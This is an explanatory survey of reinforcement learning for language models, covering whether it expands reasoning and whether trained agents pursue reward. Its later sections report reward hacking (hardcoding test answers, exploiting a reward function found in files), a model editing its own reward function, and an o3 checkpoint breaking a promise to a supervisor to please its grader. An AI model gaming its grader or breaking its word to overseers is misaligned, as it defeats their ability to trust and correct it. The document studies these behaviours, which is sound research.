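*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models had higher pass@$k$ at small $k$, but the base models had higher pass@$k$ at large $k$. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at $k = 128$. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

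The base model's correct answers don't seem to be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read its correct answers to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem the trained model solved. By contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger model (distillation) did expand the set of problems it could solve, much as a demonstration would.

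### Falling entropy

One explanation for the narrowing is that the policy stops being random enough to find alternatives. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that entropy dropped sharply early in training unless they intervened, and that performance then levelled off. They fitted the relation

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

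where $R$ is performance, $H$ is entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the run. When the entropy reaches zero, the predicted ceiling is $b - a$.

In their derivation, the fall comes from reinforcing answers that are both likely and better than average. Reinforcing a likely token concentrates the policy further, while reinforcing a rare one spreads it out. Their two remedies therefore restrict updates on tokens that combine a high probability with a large increase. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the team's page for a training library, reports that the better remedy raises the average score on seven benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter one.

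These gains are good evidence that premature commitment was limiting training. Low entropy alone is weaker evidence, since a policy that has correctly learned the answers also has low entropy. Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of a trained model until its entropy matched the base model's, and it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large $k$. Training can also fail when entropy is too high, and *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes cases where entropy explodes and noise swamps the learning signal. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) reports that entropy bonuses and similar changes to the objective give little control over what a model explores.

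### Evidence that training can go further

The main opposing evidence in 2025 came from ProRL, a project in which Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer than usual. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), they argued that prolonged training can enable a model to solve problems that the base model fails to solve even with extensive sampling. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report on prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, lists gains of 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% in logic puzzles. Such gains could come from new abilities or from more reliable use of old ones.

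To test which it was, Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models, including ProRL's second version, with the models they started from, using eight answers per problem. He divided each gain into three parts: finishing within the token limit more often, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong all eight times. After he subtracted the problems where the reverse happened, the third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and mathematics problem sets. He also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved and found a real difference in just five.

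For ProRL's second version, the whole physics gain at its training limit of about 8,000 tokens came from finishing answers within that limit. This result depends partly on a strict definition of "unsolved", which excludes problems where the starting model ran out of tokens. If those problems are included, the gain in newly solved problems is 6.7 points. Yang's models had already learned to reason at length before this training, which may leave less for the training to add.

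Abdulsalam and colleagues provide the clearest case of training that enables a model to solve problems it previously could not. They pretrained a small model on individual steps for rewriting strings, then rewarded it only for the correct final symbol. The hardest problems could not be solved one step at a time within 256 tokens. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts at each, while the trained model solved such problems within 16 attempts.

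The researchers knew the complete grammar, so they could check every step. The trained model had learned to combine several rewrites into one valid step, which it reused on other problems. A language model with 4 billion parameters showed the same result when simplifying logic circuits. In four groups of 40 problems whose step-by-step solutions would exceed the token limit, this model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts after training, while the starting model rarely solved any in 1,024. The token limit made these problems hard, so the study doesn't show that the starting model would fail without one.

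Results on some practical tasks support the same conclusion. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a model trained to write formal specifications for programs. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 96.3% of 300 problems, compared with 85.7% for its starting version. It solved 33 problems that the starting version did not, and missed only one that the starting version solved. The gap narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, but the starting version with 256 attempts still scored lower than the trained model with eight. In *KARL* (2026), a search agent did better with two attempts after training than with 16 before, although 16 attempts are too few to establish which problems the earlier model could never solve.

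The 2026 results support Yue and colleagues' view for most released mathematics and physics models, but not as a limit on reinforcement learning in general. The rewriting experiment may have turned out differently because most of its training problems were short enough to solve with individual steps, so the model earned rewards while it was still learning to combine them. In Yang's own small training run, reward raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had sampled a correct answer to it. However, *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) argues that some problems remain unlearned even when the model receives positive rewards for them.

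### A test with better starting points

Researchers can test whether exploration limited a particular agent by giving it the experience it may have missed and seeing whether its return improves. The test requires a suspected better path, which may come from a person, another agent or a search program.

1. Calculate the return of the suspected path with the training reward and discount factor. If it isn't higher than the agent's return, exploration isn't the problem.
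2. Repeat the training with several random seeds and several starting policies.
3. Start some episodes at states along the path, beginning near the reward and moving back. Then continue training from the usual start.
4. Train a copy of the agent to imitate the path, measure its return, and continue with reinforcement learning.

Measure every return from the usual starting state and without exploration bonuses. The comparisons then have different implications:

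| Result | What it implies |
|---|---|
| The path's return is no higher than the agent's | The agent's preference over this path agrees with the reward; a designer who wants the path must change the reward or the discount |
| Returns differ widely between seeds | Early samples or initial weights decided the result |
| Starting on the path leads to a lasting improvement | The agent could learn the better policy but did not reach the necessary states |
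| The agent fails even when it starts just before the reward | The fault is probably in the values, the network or the update |
| The imitating agent keeps its higher return | Exploration or the starting policy was the limit |
| The imitating agent cannot match the path | The network or its observations may be inadequate, or there may be too few demonstrations |
| The imitating agent matches the path, then gets worse | Further training is damaging a good policy, perhaps through value errors or large steps |

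Agreement between seeds is weak evidence that no better policy exists. Ten agents that each try the combination lock 10,000 times have a 91% chance of all returning 0. Disagreement is more informative, and it suggests the simple remedy of training several agents and keeping the best one. If 24% of runs commit to the worse arm of the bandit, the chance that five independent runs all do so is less than one in 1,000.

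Suppose an agent in the three-state corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$ always takes "near", but a copy trained on a demonstration of "far", "on", "on" keeps earning the higher return. The original agent's preference for "near" then came from its training history. At $\gamma = 0.7$, "near" is optimal, so ignoring the demonstration would be correct.

Giving a language model the first part of a correct solution is equivalent to starting partway along the path. The test begins by sampling the starting model many times on the failed problem. If it never succeeds in 1,024 attempts, its success rate is probably below 0.3%, and groups of eight attempts will almost never contain a correct answer. If the model can finish from halfway but not from the beginning, training it with progressively shorter openings tests whether the missing early steps were the obstacle. The final test uses the problem alone, because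 a model that succeeds only when given the opening has not learned to find the opening itself.

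## Whether a trained agent pursues its reward

When people say that an agent "maximises its reward", they may mean that it obtains the highest possible return, that its internal values match those the reward implies, or that it aims at the reward signal itself. An agent can do one of these without doing the others. In the three-state corridor, a program that always outputs "far", "on", "on" obtains the highest return without estimating any values. A deep Q-network whose estimates are all 1,000 too high also obtains the highest return, even though every estimate is wrong. An agent could also aim at reward but misjudge where it is and take "near".

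Researchers can use rollouts and exact solutions to check an agent's return and its value estimates. It is harder to test whether the agent aims at the reward signal, and researchers still disagree about how likely training is to produce an agent that does.

### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that reinforcement learning will not generally produce agents whose main aim is reward. He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

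Turner first argues that convergence theorems don't show that a real agent will pursue its reward. Value iteration propagates the value of a large reward back to the agent's present state, however distant the reward, so an agent that has converged must pursue it. Turner says that if people learned this way, they would cross the world to take cocaine. They don't, because they never try it. The theorems require an agent to try everything, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

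He then notes that in REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method for learning from samples, an episode's return only scales the policy update. The policy never receives the return as an input and isn't trained to predict it. A high return strengthens whatever computations produced the actions. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at that moment concern rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those. If the robot later works out that the button causes the updates, it still has no trained tendency to press it. It may even have a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to care about the button, and less rubbish would then reach the bin.

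Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward does not show that they pursue it, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness without making fitness their aim.

In November 2022 Turner withdrew the general statement that reward reinforces the computations before it, and in September 2023 he limited the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE. A model-free agent doesn't use a model of the environment to predict what its actions will lead to. This limit excludes deep Q-networks, which predict return. But a trained Q-network acts on stored estimates, so if the reward for "near" rose to 3 after training ended, the network would keep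 choosing "far".

### Would training select for thinking about reward?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments on the essay that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour the reward-seeking policy over time. He also thought the comparison with humans was weak evidence, because human brains seem to do much besides searching for rewarded behaviour. He argued that incomplete exploration would lead an agent to learn "the task" instead of "reward" only if the two almost never differed in training, which is a very strong condition.

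Steve Byrnes argued that incomplete exploration matters. Early in training, reward and task completion may nearly coincide, and the agent may come to value either or both. If it values the task and understands its own situation, it can avoid the cases where the two differ, much as a person avoids an addictive drug.

Lukas Finnveden found this plausible if the two differ only in drastic cases, such as when an agent seizes control of its own reward, but less plausible if they always differ slightly. A system rated by people can almost always do a little better by considering what the rater will like. An agent can't avoid a difference present in every episode, so Finnveden's point seems right for systems trained on human ratings or imperfect tests. Byrnes responded that other pressures, such as regularisation, may still favour the policy with slightly lower reward.

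How much a small difference matters depends on how often the agent already reasons about reward. Suppose it does so in a share $p$ of episodes, and this earns $d$ more on average than reasoning about the task. With a softmax policy and exact gradients, each update raises the log-odds of reasoning about reward by $\alpha\,p(1-p)\,d$. At a step size of 0.1, it takes this many updates for the share to reach one half:

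| Initial share of episodes | Extra reward of 0.5 | Extra reward of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 20,000 | about 1 million |
| 20% | about 130 | about 6,500 |

A way of thinking with a small, constant advantage does eventually win, as Christiano and Finnveden expect, but it spreads very slowly while it is rare. The calculation also assumes that the advantage lasts, and it disappears if the agent learns tricks for each task that earn just as much reward.

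A network that controls a simulated robot starts with no concept of reward, but a language model is trained on text about rewards, graders and tests before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since accepted this earlier training as a reason to think reward-seeking is more likely than he thought in 2022.

### Agents that plan

Others argue that agents with a model of their environment do pursue reward. Turner had suggested that an agent trained to fetch raspberries might avoid a far more rewarding blueberry to keep its values from changing. Jacob Cannell objected in the same discussion that an agent able to predict its own future updates could predict the higher reward too, and would go for the blueberry. He bet that EfficientZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, would go for it.

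A planner with the true reward function aims at reward in a clear sense. In the corridor, it can compare every sequence of moves and choose "far", "on", "on". If the designer raised the reward for "near" to 3 in that function, the planner would switch to "near" without any training.

Most practical planners look only a limited number of steps ahead and use learned estimates for the rest. If a planner looks one step ahead and wrongly values the first corridor state at 0.9, "far" appears to be worth 0.81 and the planner chooses "near". Such an agent pursues the reward it predicts, and its prediction can be wrong in all the ways a Q-function can. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans over all computable environments, maximises reward, but doubts that practical training produces anything like it.

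### An agent that protects its current values

Turner and Byrnes both describe agents that avoid experiences which would change what they value. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built a version of such an agent. Their method, MCVL, adds a screening step to a standard algorithm such as Double DQN or TD3. It maintains a learned model of the reward as well as a Q-function. When the reward in a new transition differs noticeably from the model's prediction, the method does the following:

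1. It copies the agent's networks twice, then trains one copy with the new transition and the other without it.
2. It runs both resulting policies from starting states of the environment.
3. It scores each run with the agent's current estimates, adding the predicted rewards for a number of steps to the Q-value at the end.
4. It stores the transition only if the policy trained with it scores at least as high as the other.

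If each score is within $\varepsilon$ of the policy's true return under the intended reward, the difference between the two scores is off by at most $2\varepsilon$. An accepted transition therefore lowers the forecast policy's intended return by at most $2\varepsilon$, and the method never rejects a transition that would raise it by more than $2\varepsilon$.

In one test environment, the agent is meant to push a box upwards, but a faulty cell at the bottom gives a reward of 5 whenever the agent steps on it. Ordinary Double DQN learned to keep stepping on the cell, which moved the box down, while the screened agent kept moving the box up. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robots, screened agents did about as well at the intended task as agents trained on the intended reward.

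The unscreened agents adopted the unintended reward once they found it, which counts against the idea that agents usually preserve their early values. The screened agents kept their earlier values, but only because the researchers gave them a procedure for doing so. The procedure depended on looking ahead. When Opryshko and colleagues instead compared the policies before and after a single update, the check was unreliable, because the Q-function and the reward model already favoured the new behaviour by the time the policy changed.

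The method also preserves bad values. Suppose an agent in the corridor has a reward model that predicts 1 for "near" and 0 for everything else. When the agent discovers the reward of 2, training on that transition would produce the policy "far", "on", "on". The current reward model scores this policy at 0 and "near" at 1, so the agent rejects the transition and continues to take "near". The guarantee still holds, but it offers no protection because $\varepsilon$ is so large here. In the experiments, the method did no better than the ordinary algorithm unless it was pretrained on initial data without any exploits.

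Screening also complicates the comparison between an agent's values and its reward. A successfully screened agent has the wrong values and policy when judged against the reward it observes, which includes the faulty cell. This departure from the specified reward occurs because the agent's designers intended it.

### Errors that look like goals

An agent that takes "near" when "far" is optimal may have learned to pursue something other than reward, such as ending episodes quickly. The same choice could also come from an agent with no competing goal, if a poor fit or too little data left its estimate for "far" at 0.9, or if policy gradient training stalled before "on" became likely.

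Repeated tests can help distinguish error from pursuit of a different goal. Error often varies between training runs and shrinks as the estimates improve, while a different goal should produce consistent choices in new situations. Consistent choices are not conclusive, however, because networks also make systematic errors. The CoinRun agent ran right in level after level, which could reflect a goal of reaching the end or a habit of moving right.

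Good behaviour is equally ambiguous, because different motives could earn equally high reward in training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes three kinds. An AI could pursue reward itself. It could pursue some long-term goal and seek reward because that keeps it in use. Or it could have a collection of narrower motives, each suited to some of the training tasks. The paper uses "motive" to mean a model that helps predict behaviour, without assuming that a part of the network corresponds to it.

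If training rewards all three motives equally, other influences determine which one the model learns. Mallen and Shlegeris mention what the model learned before reinforcement learning, how simple each motive is to represent, and how much reasoning it needs. Narrow motives need less reasoning but help less in unfamiliar tasks, where a general motive such as seeking reward can still guide the agent. Models also finish training well short of the highest possible reward, partly because they never try some of the behaviour that would earn it. They could therefore still learn the motives the designers intended, even if another motive would earn more.

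### Experiments on language models

By 2025, language models were often reward hacking, or earning reward in ways their designers did not intend. For example, a model might hardcode the answers to a program's tests instead of writing the program. Some people took this as evidence against Turner's essay. Turner replied that such a model has found an unintended solution, which doesn't show that it values the reward signal for its own sake. He pointed to a 2024 experiment by Anthropic in which a model edited its own reward function in only 45 of 32,768 trials. His distinction is fair, but the experiment is limited evidence for his view, because a model can aim at reward without editing its reward function.

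Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, also separate the two ideas in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). A model that always skips difficult tests may be following a narrow habit, while one that thinks constantly about its grader may behave well. The researchers define reward-seeking as how strongly a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is broader than Turner's definition because it includes models that want the grader's approval only as a means to something else.

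Simply telling a model what the grader prefers is a poor test, because the model may recognise it as one. In an example from the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs through training:

1. They generated thousands of articles, memos and other documents describing a world in which the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer the opposite.
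2. They trained one copy of the model to predict the text of these documents.
3. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies programming tasks and compared how often each style appeared.

If each copy uses the style it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The documents need to describe both preferences, because otherwise a model that aims to help users might assume they like whatever the grader likes.

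The team checked the method on three models, each trained to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly found that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

They then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader increased during training. The balance between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

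A further experiment set honesty against finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to complete a programming task. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants completion |
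|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A model whose only goal was to finish the task would break the promise about equally often under both beliefs, and one that followed OpenAI's leadership would break it more often under the second. The late checkpoint broke it more often under the first, which is strong evidence that its beliefs about the grader affected its choice.

The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early checkpoint, probably because they made honesty more prominent. Højmark and colleagues concluded that the trend could not be adequately explained by later checkpoints simply absorbing or recalling the documents better. They also mention evidence from another model, Anthropic's Claude Fable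 5. Steering its internal activity against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

### Following a known grader and searching for reward

Training that encouraged reward hacking also increased the measured tendency to side with the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested two open-weight models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack programming tasks. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

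Yudelson and Ivanov reached a more cautious conclusion in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, after training the same two base models on a wide range of hackable programming tasks. The models learned to hack and sometimes found new exploits in unfamiliar environments, but hacking increased most in tasks similar to the training ones. The researchers argue that if the models had acquired a general drive for reward, hacking should have increased fairly evenly wherever it was possible.

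In a maze task, a model could have searched the computer's files for the reward function and found a way to exploit it. Models usually didn't search very hard, but the few times one found the file, it exploited the function. Yudelson and Ivanov concluded that the models had learned a set of hacks and a slight preference for using them.

The two findings are compatible because switching coding styles is effortless for a model, but finding an exploit takes work and skill. A model may do what it already expects the grader to reward without searching for other ways to earn reward. A model that searches little may also still be pursuing reward. Some of the models were wrong about what would earn it, and Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that longer or better training might have produced a more consistent drive to earn reward.

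### Choices that would separate the positions

The competing explanations predict different choices once reward and the task no longer coincide:

| What the agent pursues | Reward without the task, or the task without reward | A new belief about what the grader rewards | High reward for bad behaviour that developers will then train away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Takes the reward | Follows the belief | Accepts |
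| The intended task | Completes the task | Keeps to the task | Declines |
| Influence after training | Chooses whichever keeps it in use | Follows the belief while this helps it stay in use | Declines |
| Whatever worked in similar situations | Chooses the more familiar option | Changes little | Depends on what it resembles |

The offer in the last column comes from Mallen and Shlegeris. It must be credible, since an agent that suspects a trick may decline for that reason alone.

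The tester should first check that the agent correctly predicts which option earns reward and which completes the task. An agent that pursues reward but mistakes the task option for the rewarded one will appear to prefer the task. Both options should also be easy to carry out, so that the choice doesn't reflect a lack of skill.

The o3 experiment is a version of the test with new beliefs, and the late o3 checkpoint behaved more like an agent that pursues reward than one that pursues the intended task. The experiment did not offer reward without a completed task, so Turner's narrower claim remains open. Turner predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimiser. He has said that a system would refute this if it chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied situations, without any instruction or demonstration to do so, and also tried to influence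 the reward signal itself.
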